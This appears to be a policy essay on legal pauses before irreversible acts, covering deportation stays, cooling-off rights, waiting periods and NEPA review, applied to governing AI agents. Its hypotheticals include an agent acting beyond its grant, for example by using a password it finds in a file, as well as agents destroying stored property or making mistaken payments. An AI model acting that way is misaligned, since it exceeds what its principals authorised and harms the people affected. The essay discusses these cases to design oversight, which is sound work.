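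In 2012 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that France had denied De Souza Ribeiro an effective remedy for his right to family life. The case note *De Souza Ribeiro v France* reports that the court nevertheless refused to require automatic suspension of removal for such claims, reserving it for threats to life and risks of ill-treatment. This leaves a gap, because the remedy is worth little unless a court examines a family's case before removal, yet filing the case need not stop the removal. France later introduced a remedy that suspends removal anyway.

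In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the Grand Chamber considered the case of Tunisians who had reached Italy by sea and whom Italy had sent home as a group. They complained of collective expulsion but did not claim that they faced death or ill-treatment in Tunisia. The Court decided that Italy had not violated their right to a remedy merely because an appeal would not suspend their removal. According to LawEuro's summary, they were still entitled to an effective chance to challenge the decision and to have an independent and impartial body examine the challenge thoroughly enough. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* criticised the ruling as a step back. The criticism has force, because a group expelled too quickly for individual hearings also includes people whose fears nobody has asked about. But the Court found that the Italian authorities had identified each applicant and given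 each a genuine chance to object.

In Europe, whether an appeal automatically stops a person's removal depends on what may happen to them after arrival. American courts have instead asked whether the government can bring the person back.

### An assurance that people could return

Until 1996, most people who appealed against deportation from the United States could remain in the country until the court decided. The Supreme Court explains in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that this was necessary because courts could not review a deportation order once the person had left. Congress then changed both rules, so that an appeal could continue from abroad but no longer stopped removal unless the court ordered a stay.

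A stay suspends the order that authorises an action, whereas an injunction bars someone from acting, but the tests for the two are similar. For a stay, a court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to win, whether he would suffer irreparable injury without one, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies. Jean Marc Nken, who said he would face persecution if removed to Cameroon, persuaded the US Supreme Court to apply these factors rather than a much stricter standard that the government had proposed. But the Court held that removal alone is not irreparable injury, because the government can help people return if they win their appeals and can restore their immigration status.

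The government had told the Court that its "policy and practice" was to return people who won their cases after being removed. After a lawsuit over the records behind that claim, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government in the Supreme Court, wrote to correct it. *DOJ Tells of Error on Immigration Policy*, in the ABA Journal, reports that no systematic procedure for returning people had existed. Denniston (2012), in *Regrets, but no apology*, reports that the office said it had acted in good faith and promised new steps. A later report from the NYU School of Law found that people who had won their cases still struggled to come back. The holding that removal isn't inherently irreparable remained in place, although the assurance behind it was wrong.

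Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case cast further doubt on that reasoning. In March 2025 the government mistakenly deported him to El Salvador, where he was imprisoned. It then told a court that it was unable to bring him back. In April the Supreme Court ordered the government to facilitate his release, and in June the government brought him back to face criminal charges. His return was possible, but only after another government had held him for almost three months, and returning him could not undo that detention.

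The government had thus overstated in *Nken* how easily it could reverse a removal, which made a stay seem less necessary. When a judge later told it to reverse one, it said it could not. The circumstances differed, and the need for El Salvador's cooperation was a real obstacle. Still, a court has a poor basis for refusing a stop if it asks only the party that wants to act whether the action can be undone.

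### How much notice does an objection need?

Abrego Garcia's case influenced the next dispute, over President Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 in 2025 to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. In *Trump v. J.G.G.*, on 7 April, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had to bring their challenges where they were detained, in habeas petitions, which ask a court to review a person's detention. Vladeck notes in *The Supreme Court's (Alien Enemies Act) Patience is Wearing Thin* that the justices unanimously required the government to notify detainees early enough, and in such a way, that they could actually file.

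Ten days later, according to detainees in Texas, officers handed out notices and told them they would be removed "tonight or tomorrow". The U.S. Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) describes what happened next. At 12:34 a.m. on 18 April, the detainees' lawyers asked a district court for an emergency order. They had no ruling by 3:02 p.m., so they appealed. That afternoon the government drove detainees to an airport and later returned them to the detention facility. It promised a court that nobody would leave that day, but reserved the right to remove them starting at midnight. At 11:52 p.m. Texas time, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove them.

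On 16 May, seven justices held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest removal, "surely does not pass muster". A detainee needs enough time and information to reach a lawyer, file a petition and seek relief. The majority gave particular weight to the government's claim that it could not bring Abrego Garcia back. The ABA Journal reports that the notice was in English only, and that the government's procedure gave detainees 12 hours to say whether they wanted to object. Their lawyers asked for at least 30 days. The Court left the length of notice to the appeals court.

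Justice Alito objected that the district court had been working diligently, had given the government a very short deadline to reply, and had seen little evidence that removal was imminent. *SCOTUS Enjoins Alien Enemies Act Removals*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, stresses that a person who only wants to stay gains from every delay, even if their case is hopeless. That is a good reason to decide weak cases quickly, but not to remove people before anyone can tell which cases are weak.

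In September 2025 a panel of the appeals court accepted a revised notice procedure but ruled that the Act did not authorise the removals. The full court set that decision aside the same month to rehear the case.

### A pause for agents

Any equivalent of these rules for AI agents is an inference, because courts and legislators did not write the originals for agents. Suppose a self-storage company lets an agent deal with unpaid units. The agent treats a failed card payment as a sign that the renter has abandoned unit 214, and books a clearance firm to destroy its contents on Thursday. On Tuesday the renter finds out and writes that she has paid by bank transfer and that the unit holds her late mother's photographs.

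**The objection should trigger the pause.** If the clearance continues until an employee has read her message, t<sub>s</sub> counts against her, as it did against the man in French Guiana. The company's software should therefore stop the clearance when the message arrives. An agent may misread or forget an instruction to wait, so the software should suspend its authority, as a stay does, by blocking its permission to clear unit 214. The software must also notify the clearance firm, which could otherwise arrive on Thursday with a valid booking.

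**Someone has to decide who may trigger the pause.** If only the account holder can, the renter's sister can't save the furniture she keeps in the unit. But letting anyone do it would allow a person with a grudge to have another agent object to every clearance the company books. A reasonable rule would give an automatic pause to anyone who could plausibly lose something in the unit, and let others ask an employee to order one. Requiring a deposit like the one rollup challengers post would deter abuse, but it would also deter people who have a good objection and little money.

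**The company should screen out weak objections quickly.** An employee could check within a day whether the message identifies the action, the likely loss and a reason to think the action is wrong. In *Sarkisov v. Bondi* (2025), on FindLaw, an appeals court refused to stay a removal because the two-page request did not address the merits and only asserted irreparable harm. The company should be more lenient than the court, since the renter may not know why the agent acted. It could use something like Ginsburg's sliding scale and accept weaker evidence of a mistake when the loss would be permanent. The pause should last until the employee has decided, and a second message with the same content should not start another pause.

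**Urgent action needs an exception.** If petrol is leaking from the unit, the company can't wait for a dispute about a bank transfer. Following the German model, an employee would record why the danger can't wait, and someone else could restore the pause. The agent should not be able to declare an emergency, because it may misread a report of a leak just as it misread the payment. Even in an emergency, the company would only need to remove the petrol and could leave the photographs.

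The user whose agent sent $1,000 to a stranger had no reason to object until the payment was final, so a pause that starts only when someone objects would not have helped her.

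## Do waiting periods and cooling-off rights work?

A statutory waiting period delays commitment by forbidding an act until a fixed time has passed, and it starts without anyone having to object. Under a cooling-off right, the buyer commits immediately but can withdraw within a fixed time without giving a reason. For example, an American who buys a handgun in a state with a waiting period has to wait to take it home, while a European who orders a coat online can send it back after receiving it.

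Railway's 48-hour hold lets customers catch a mistake, but legislators wrote most of these rules to protect people from their own hasty choices. Contestation protects people from someone else's choices, so they need a different amount of time. A person who has just bought something already knows about it and can cancel it herself, so t<sub>d</sub> and t<sub>r</sub> are both close to zero and she has the whole period to think. An outsider loses part of the period to discovery and review, so if buyers make little use of three days, outsiders will probably do worse.

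| Rule | Length | What happens meanwhile | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun wait, some US states | Usually 3 to 14 days | The shop keeps the gun | The buyer |
| Medicaid consent to sterilisation | 30 days | The surgeon can't operate | The patient |
| US door-to-door sales | 3 business days | The seller may deliver and take payment | The buyer |
| US loan secured on a home | 3 business days | The lender keeps the money | Any owner living there whose share secures the loan |
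| EU online purchases | 14 days | The buyer may receive and inspect the goods | The buyer |

### Handguns

States impose handgun waits to stop people from acting on an impulse to shoot themselves or someone else, as *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* explains. The wait also gives police time to check whether a customer is buying for someone who isn't legally allowed to own a gun. In January 2024, six states and Washington, D.C., had waits for all firearms, and four states had them for certain types.

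The case for waiting is strongest for suicide. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, about 90% of attempts with a firearm are fatal, a far higher share than with other common methods. Most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide, so delaying a gun purchase until a crisis passes may prevent a death. The delay can't help someone who already has a gun at home.

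In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin used every change in state waiting periods since 1970 to compare gun deaths in states that changed their law with gun deaths in states that didn't. This method accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends, but not for other things that changed in a state at the same time as its law. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%, or 22–35 fewer gun suicides a year in the average state (suicide figures quoted in *Achieving health equity in US suicides*).

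As a further test, they used a federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on some states from 1994. Those states hadn't chosen the wait, so their own politics can't explain its timing. Gun homicides again fell in those states relative to others. But the law also required background checks, and their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the wait.

A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, found much smaller effects. It estimated how several kinds of gun law affected death rates from the fifth year after they took effect, using ratios where 1 means no change and 0.9 means 10% fewer deaths. For waiting periods, the ratio was 0.98 for gun suicides (95% interval 0.91 to 1.06) and 0.99 for gun homicides (0.87 to 1.14). The homicide interval excludes a 17% fall, and the suicide interval includes a 7% fall but not an 11% fall. For all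 firearm deaths together, the ratio was 0.95, and the researchers put the probability that waiting periods reduce these deaths at 86%.

A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* rates the evidence on waiting periods and gun suicides as "moderate", so a small reduction in suicides seems likely, but the large effect on homicides looks doubtful. A suicidal buyer can be saved by changing her own mind, whereas a potential homicide victim has to rely on the buyer to reconsider and can't influence that decision because nobody tells her about the purchase.

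Extreme risk protection orders come closer to contestation. In 21 states and Washington, D.C., relatives, police officers and sometimes doctors can ask a court to temporarily remove a person's firearms. A woman can request an order if she knows that her brother is dangerous and has a gun. A waiting period would give her a few days to act before he receives the gun, but the shop has no duty to tell her that he has bought one.

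### Thirty days before a sterilisation

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, requires patients to wait 30 days between signing a consent form and being sterilised. Federal officials introduced the rule in the 1970s, after it emerged that doctors and public clinics had sterilised poor women under pressure or without their consent. The wait also protects people from someone else's decision. If a doctor presses a woman to sign during labour, he can't operate the same day, and she can talk to her family at home before deciding. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a sterilisation, but they often fail.

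Many women want the operation right after giving birth, when they are already in hospital, but the rule can prevent this. A woman due on 1 June, for example, has to sign the form by 2 May. If she first discusses sterilisation with her doctor on 10 May, Medicaid won't pay for it straight after the birth, even if she has wanted it for years. She would have to come back for a separate operation while caring for a newborn. The rule shortens the wait to 72 hours for premature births and emergency abdominal surgery, but neither exception would help her if she gave birth on her due date.

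*Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30–50% of patients who want sterilisation after a birth leave hospital without it. In Chicago, only 51.1% of 231 patients with a documented plan had the operation immediately after giving birth. Several studies found that the most common reason was not having a valid Medicaid form. Other reasons included anaemia, a shortage of available operating rooms and patients' requests to wait.

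*Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients who could not get the operation after a birth, 17% of whom became pregnant again within 27 months. The study doesn't show how many would have avoided pregnancy without the 30-day rule, since some missed the operation for other reasons. These figures also don't show how many women used the 30 days to escape an operation they didn't want. Researchers can count unfulfilled requests in hospital records, but there is little record of women who felt pressured to have surgery and then decided against it.

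Lower-income women and women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get the sterilisation they want. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* names the 30-day rule as one plausible reason, partly because signing in time requires access to prenatal care. The rule thus burdens many of the people it was meant to protect. Letting women who are sure waive the wait could weaken the rule's protection, because a doctor who could pressure a patient into signing the consent form could also pressure her into signing the waiver.

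### Three days after the salesman leaves

Cooling-off rights for door-to-door sales were a response to salesmen who were hard to get out of the house. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reproduces an encyclopedia company's script from a Senate hearing in the 1960s. The visitor says that he isn't a salesman and offers a 20-volume set free in return for a letter praising it. He then says that the family only has to pay for yearbooks, at 9 cents a day for ten years, which comes to almost $330. Saying that nobody wants to post dimes for a decade, he suggests they pay the same total at 45 cents a day for two years.

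The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, lets buyers cancel door-to-door purchases of more than $25 within three business days. The seller must provide a written notice in bold type. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutes Allowing Consumers "Cooling Off" Periods to Rescind Contracts*, the notice must explain that the buyer may cancel until midnight on the third business day. The three days give the buyer time to compare prices or discuss the purchase with a spouse after the salesman has gone.

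Few buyers cancel. *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2014) reports on Sovern's analysis of answers from 155 businesses that had to offer cooling-off rights. More than two-thirds said customers never or almost never cancelled, and only five said they lost more than 10% of their customers this way.

Sovern offered two explanations in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). Sellers may make better offers because they know buyers can cancel, in which case the right works without anyone using it, or the right may do no good. When the FTC considered its rule, some state officials reported that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced similar rights, but Sovern notes that other statements cast doubt on this.

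His comparison of notices suggests that some buyers would probably have cancelled if they had known they could. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. If buyers kept their purchases only because they were satisfied, hearing about the right should have made little difference. However, sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and sellers reported their own cancellation rates.

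More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered the question said the cooling-off right had cost them nothing or very little. But Sovern warns that a right people don't use can do harm if legislators believe it has solved the problem and stop looking for a better solution.

### A loan the lender can't pay out yet

Since 1968, the Truth in Lending Act has given many American borrowers three business days to cancel a loan secured on their home. If a homeowner signs for a $40,000 loan on Monday to replace her roof, she can cancel until midnight on Thursday. Until then, the roofer can't start work and the lender can't release the money to her or the roofer, though it may place the money in escrow, held by a third party. If she cancels on Wednesday, her old roof is still in place and nobody has to recover the money.

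Without that delay, the right to cancel is less useful because the borrower may already have spent the money. Under the same law, she may be able to cancel for up to three years, instead of three days, if the lender fails to give her the required notice or disclosures. Suppose she cancels after two years, when the roofer has been paid and the old roof is in a landfill. The lender has to give up its claim on the house and return her interest and fees, but she has to repay the $40,000 and may not be able to.

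Unlike most cooling-off rights, this one also protects people from someone else's choice. If the homeowner's husband co-owns the house, lives there and has pledged his share as security, he can cancel too, even if only she is borrowing. His cancellation counts for both of them, and the lender must give each of them notice of the right. In agent terms, he is an affected party who gets notice, time and the power to stop the transaction before the lender releases the money.

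The rule also lets borrowers waive the waiting period in an emergency, such as when a storm has torn off the roof, by describing the emergency in a signed statement. Everyone entitled to cancel has to sign, and the lender can't supply a printed form. This makes it harder for the lender to hide a waiver among the other papers, though a lender could still dictate one. According to Sovern, the right to cancel doesn't cover loans to buy or build a home.

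### What European buyers can't send back

In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. For goods, the period runs from delivery, so the buyer can inspect them first. A buyer who withdraws sends the goods back, usually at her own expense, and the seller refunds the price and standard delivery. Because this right reverses a purchase instead of delaying it, it depends on the seller still having the money and on the goods being fit to return.

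EU consumers have long had the right to withdraw from online contracts, but Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* notes that they often had to search for forms or write emails to use it. Since 19 June 2026, online traders have had to provide a withdrawal function on their website or app, as De Smedt explains in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The consumer selects it, identifies the contract and confirms in a second step. The trader must then acknowledge the withdrawal, which gives the consumer proof that she acted in time.

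The exceptions are more important for irreversible actions. Mondaq's *EU introduces mandatory withdrawal button for online consumer contracts* lists bespoke goods, perishable goods and certain hotel bookings. A trader can't easily resell an engraved ring, week-old salmon or a hotel room for a night that has passed. The right also ends when a trader has fully performed a service, if the consumer agreed to an immediate start and accepted the loss of the right. According to Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026), a consumer who withdraws while the service is still running pays for the share already received.

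European law therefore gives consumers the strongest protection where undoing a purchase is fairly cheap. Most of the purchases it covers would fall in reversibility classes R1 or R2, and most exceptions in R3 or R4. The exceptions are fair to the jeweller, who did nothing wrong and would otherwise bear the loss, but an agent's worst purchases are likely to fall within them. The user gets her money back if the agent orders the wrong coat, but she may have no right to withdraw if it misspells a name on a €900 ring. A cooling-off right also wouldn't have applied to the misdirected $1,000 payment, because it wasn't a purchase.

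The rule is different for digital content. A buyer who wants to watch a film immediately must first expressly agree to this and acknowledge that she will lose her right to withdraw. The law thus gives her a warning beforehand instead of a remedy afterwards. That is reasonable for a person at a screen, even if many people tick the box without reading it.

### When an agent does the buying

If an agent ticks the box, the warning may not reach any human. It is uncertain whether the agent's tick counts as the consumer's acknowledgement. The European Commission has proposed that traders should no longer have to tell consumers about the withdrawal right in advance if those consumers have agreed to lose it. According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission sees little point in explaining a right that can't be used. That reasoning makes sense for a consumer who has just given up the right herself, but less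 so for one whose agent gave it up for her.

Delegation also changes the purpose of a cooling-off right. A user who returns a coat that her agent chose is correcting the agent's choice, and she may be seeing the coat for the first time. The right then works much like contesting the agent's action afterwards, except that she doesn't have to prove a mistake. This works well for goods because she is likely to notice a delivery. For services, however, the 14 days start when the agent agrees to the contract. If the agent takes out a gym membership on 1 March and she notices the payment on 20 March, she is five days too late. The withdrawal period is longer if the trader failed to inform her of the right, but the trader may have sent that information to an inbox that the agent manages.

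The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would set rules for these purchases. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that when users first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts or none. They could set criteria such as a maximum price, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) adds time limits. They could change their choice at any time. The proposal's explanatory recitals state that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, even if the user has opted out of confirmation.

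The assurance that the user keeps all her rights does little for the ring, because she never had a right to withdraw from a contract for engraved jewellery. William Fry says the agent would have to ask the user, regardless of her settings, when its provider receives payment for proposing the contract or has another conflict of interest. Legislators could extend this requirement to purchases without a withdrawal right. An agent could then buy the coat by itself but would have to show the user the engraving before ordering the ring.

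Even that check would not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction. The proposal treats the agent's act as the consumer's own and, according to William Fry, leaves the validity of contracts to national law. It also excludes financial services from the rules on agents' purchases. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

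British regulators have so far concentrated on agents that businesses use. They asked for views on agentic AI in late 2025, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop whose agent handles refunds must make sure the agent respects cancellation rights. The CMA recommends that an experienced person regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, including whether it applies the right time limits and amounts. The guidance helps a customer if a shop's agent rejects their valid withdrawal, but it doesn't cover agents that buy for consumers, so it doesn't help the user with the misspelled ring.

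Agents could also make cancelling much more common. Sellers in Sovern's study found cooling-off rights cheap partly because so few buyers used them, and many of the buyers who didn't cancel probably forgot or never knew they could. An agent can track the deadline, notice a lower price on day 12 and use the withdrawal function within seconds. Sellers may respond by raising prices or by offering more personalised goods, which buyers can't return.

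## Can public review stop an irreversible commitment?

A cooling-off right belongs to the person who made the purchase. Someone who lives beside a planned mine has no purchase to cancel, and winning a lawsuit after the digging won't restore the hillside. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. The procedure has five steps:

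1. **Trigger.** A federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. A private project can count if it needs a federal permit. If the agency is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a short environmental assessment, and the review ends there if this finds no significant impact.
2. **Impact statement.** Otherwise officials write an environmental impact statement, which describes the foreseeable effects, the harm the agency can't avoid, and reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing.
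3. **Comment.** The responsible official must consult others and seek comments, as ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, explains. Agencies have usually published a draft, invited the public to comment and answered the comments in the final version.
4. **Decision.** The agency decides whether to go ahead and gives its reasons.
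5. **Court review.** Opponents can sue. A court checks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, but doesn't decide whether the project is a good idea.

The impact statement must also list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the project would involve, according to the current text from the Department of Energy (2025). The word "Federal" was added when Congress amended the law in 2023, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The law includes these commitments only as one item in a list of what the statement must contain, but courts turned that item into a rule about timing, under which the agency must finish the statement before it makes such a commitment. Courts then had to decide when an agency commits itself.

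### The lease or the first well?

In 1980, companies applied for oil and gas leases in the Palisades, 247,000 acres of roadless national forest in Idaho and Wyoming. The Forest Service decided it didn't need an environmental impact statement yet, because signing a lease disturbs no soil, few leases lead to drilling, and the government would study each company's plans when the company submitted them.

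About 80% of the land was highly sensitive, and the leases there barred companies from using the surface unless the Forest Service specifically approved it. On the other 28,000 acres or so, the government had given up the power to forbid all roads and wells, though it could still make a company move a road away from a stream, for example. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, appealed only over these acres.

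In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government made an "irrevocable commitment to allow some surface disturbing activities" when it signed oil and gas leases, even if drilling began years later. The judges dismissed the forecast that little drilling would follow as "a prophecy", because the agency had to consider what the leases could lead to. The agency could either write a full environmental impact statement before leasing or postpone it, provided it kept the power to refuse all activity until it had studied a site-specific plan.

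The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. The trial judge had required an impact statement before the sale of any lease, because he feared a "piecemeal invasion of the forests". The appeals court required one only where the government had given up its veto. In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), the same court explained that selling a lease while keeping a full veto isn't the "go/no go point of commitment". A company could therefore buy leases on two neighbouring plots on the same day, with only one of the sales being irreversible.

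A lease is not necessarily an irreversible commitment. In an endangered species dispute summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Village of False Pass v. Clark*, a court found that an offshore lease sale was not one. The law on offshore drilling requires further environmental reviews at the development stage.

But the trial judge in *Conner* had a point, because a veto is only useful if officials keep it. A committee of the National Academies noted that the land agency can waive the ban on using the surface. The committee recommended that every onshore lease let the agency stop further activity when serious harm is likely and the benefits of stopping outweigh the costs, with compensation for the company's direct costs. That would make it easier for officials to stop a project after a company has spent money on it.

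*Bob Marshall* added a duty that starts before the point of commitment. The case concerned Deep Creek, 42,000 acres in Montana with a perfect score in the government's wilderness rating and a good chance of containing natural gas. The court held that officials had to seriously consider issuing no leases there, even where they kept a full veto and so didn't yet need an impact statement. People already disagreed about how the land should be used, and a lease would make gas development more likely.

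### Why a half-built causeway is hard to remove

Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 uninhabited acres opposite an existing two-berth terminal at Mack Point. The plan included a causeway to the mainland. Here the agencies did write an impact statement, but the Sierra Club called it inadequate and asked a court to stop the work while the case was heard. The trial judge refused, reasoning that the harm wasn't irreparable because Maine could remove the causeway and restore the habitat if it lost.

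Judge Stephen Breyer disagreed in the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). A causeway may be physically easy to remove, but by the time the court rules, the state has spent money on it, workers and suppliers depend on the project, and new businesses on the island may be lobbying to keep the road. Officials who then receive a better impact statement are unlikely to choose differently. Breyer called this the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller". He built on an earlier ruling about oil leases off Massachusetts. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), his court treated a decision made without a proper statement in that case as the harm that NEPA is meant to prevent.

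The argument depends on how little a court can order under NEPA. Breyer compared NEPA with an Alaskan law that protects land people use for hunting and fishing. That law limits the result as well as the procedure, because an agency may take no more land than it needs and must take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. If officials choose badly, a court can order them to change the project, even late. Under NEPA, a court can normally only send them back to write and read a better environmental impact statement. A right to be considered therefore loses value faster than a right to a particular result, because it helps only while officials are still open to persuasion.

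Under Breyer's opinion, courts still weigh the harms on both sides before deciding whether a violation justifies stopping a project, as they do under the later *Winter* test. He sent the case back for the trial judge to do so, and the judge then halted the terminal, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*. Maine abandoned the plan in 1996, but the causeway is still there.

### What commenters can't demand

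The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort in a sparsely populated valley in Washington State, on 3,900 acres of national forest and 1,165 acres of private land. According to AASHTO, an association of state transport officials, the impact statement contained only a conceptual plan for reducing the damage, and opponents wanted a complete one. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court drew a "fundamental distinction," quoted by HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of the state's history, between discussing such measures in enough detail and having to adopt them. The ruling allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is informed, so commenters can make officials consider a problem but can't make them solve it.

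In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that the board should have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil at its destination. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that all eight participating justices sided with the board. The Court held that agencies need not study other projects that are separate in time and place. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes the five-justice majority, which summarized the courts' role in one word, "Deference". Justice Sotomayor thought the result "follows inexorably from our precedent". The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts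 to disagree about how much has changed.

*Peterson* probably remains good law after this ruling, because the government itself had given the companies the right to drill on the land it leased. But Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points to another part of *Seven County* that is in tension with *Marsh*. A court that finds an error doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency corrects it. If construction continues in the meantime, the project gains the momentum Breyer described, and the corrected statement may arrive too late to be useful.

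Congress and the White House have shortened the procedure. The 2023 amendments generally give agencies two years for an impact statement and one for an environmental assessment. Since July 2025, companies have been able to pay a fee to halve these deadlines. Under the U.S. Code, officials deciding whether a project needs an impact statement or an assessment don't have to commission new research unless it is essential and affordable. The White House Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew the regulations that had guided all agencies since the 1970s, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

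Those regulations had given the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft statement. The statute itself requires agencies to ask for comments only when they announce that they are starting a statement, and several agencies have since made comments on the draft optional. At the start, people can say what worries them, but they can't yet check the agency's claims and calculations. On Sears Island, the Sierra Club and three federal agencies responded to specific claims in the draft, arguing, for instance, that the economy would need only two new berths until 2010, so the state didn't need a site with room for six.

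### How long does it take, and is it worth it?

The Council on Environmental Quality found that the 1,276 environmental impact statements agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from first announcement to decision, with a median of 3.5. These were unusually large projects. Most federal decisions fall into categories that agencies have exempted from detailed review.

Estimates of how often people sue under NEPA depend on which decisions are counted, because lawsuits are rare overall but common for large projects such as power lines. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), counted all NEPA decisions, including exempt ones, and found about one lawsuit for every 450. Bennon and Wilson, in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023), looked only at large projects with an impact statement. They found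 that 28% of these projects faced lawsuits, as did nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

The solar figure is the best argument against the delay. While a solar farm is delayed, a gas or coal plant may keep running, and the pollution from those years is irreversible too. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster permits, counted 387 appeals court cases between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the average dispute ended 4.2 years after the environmental review. This suggests that many good projects were delayed needlessly. Some opponents may not mind losing, because a few years' delay can drive investors away.

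Supporters of the procedure can reply that court records miss most of its benefits, such as when an official moves a road after reading a comment and no one sues. Agencies may also win so often because the risk of a lawsuit makes them careful. Not all of the 4.5 years is due to NEPA, since projects also wait for money, for other permits and for companies to change their plans.

These figures don't measure how much damage the reviews prevented, so they can't settle whether the delay is worthwhile. But they do suggest that deadlines for the agency's own work and for the courts could save far more time than cutting public comment. A 45-day comment period is about 3.5% of the median review. Answering the comments takes longer, but dropping this step would still save fairly little time and would remove the public's best chance to find mistakes.

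### Contesting an agent's authority

NEPA deals with harm to the physical environment, so it wouldn't normally apply when a government agency starts using an AI agent. The lease cases still suggest that when an agent's actions happen too fast for public comment, the public could comment before someone gives the agent the power to take them. That decision can wait for months, and like the decision to grant a lease, it is the last point at which a person decides whether a whole class of actions may happen.

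Suppose the welfare agency whose agent could close benefits cases announces in March that it wants to give the agent this power in September, and publishes draft rules. A legal aid office reads that the agent will treat an unanswered letter as a withdrawal, and replies that homeless clients often get their post weeks late. The agency can then change the rule for everyone before the agent closes any cases. If the review takes officials 200 hours and the agent handles 50,000 renewals a year, that is about 14 seconds per renewal in the first year, far less than a separate hearing on each one would take.

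**The review should cover everything the agent can do**, even if the agency says the agent will hardly ever close a case. The Forest Service said much the same about drilling, but the court looked at what the leases allowed. The draft should therefore list every command the agent can give, with its reversibility class. A permission to read files needs little discussion, but a permission in R3 or R4 should trigger a full review. Such a list would have shown Jer Crane of PocketOS what his token could do.

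**The agency can postpone the full review if it keeps a real veto.** It could let the agent draft closures while an official decides each one. This would resemble a lease that bars all use of the surface without approval. After six months, the agency would also know how often officials had rejected the drafts. But an official who approves 200 closures at a time without reading them has in effect waived the veto. Requiring the agent to log every closure and send a letter would not be enough either, because that puts conditions on closures without letting anyone refuse them.

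**Comments have to come before the agency depends on the agent.** The *Peterson* court wanted review to happen "when the decisionmaker retains a maximum range of options". If the agency has signed a five-year contract and dismissed half its caseworkers, it could still switch the agent off in September, but it would have nobody to take over its work. The dismissals may be the real point of commitment. As in *Bob Marshall*, the agency should also consider early on whether to give the agent this power at all.

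**A change in the agent's powers should reopen public review.** Developers replace models every few months, so full reviews of every version would never end. The agency could instead test new versions against the old error rate, and invite comments again only if the agent did worse or received a new permission in R3 or R4.

Public review can't replace notice to the person affected. In March, the recipient whom the agent will later confuse with another woman doesn't know this will happen. She could comment on mistaken identity in general, but she couldn't point out that her date of birth differs from the other woman's. Many recipients will never see the announcement, so organisations will write most of the comments. Reviewing the grant also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it, for example by using a password it finds in a file.

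*Robertson* exposed another weakness, which is that the agency could admit that it expects 100 wrongful closures a year, answer every comment, and go ahead. A rule modeled on the Alaskan law would be better because it would let the agency give the agent only the powers it needs, and only after taking reasonable steps to limit the harm. A court could then order the agency to withdraw the agent's power to close cases if having the agent only draft closures would save nearly as much time.

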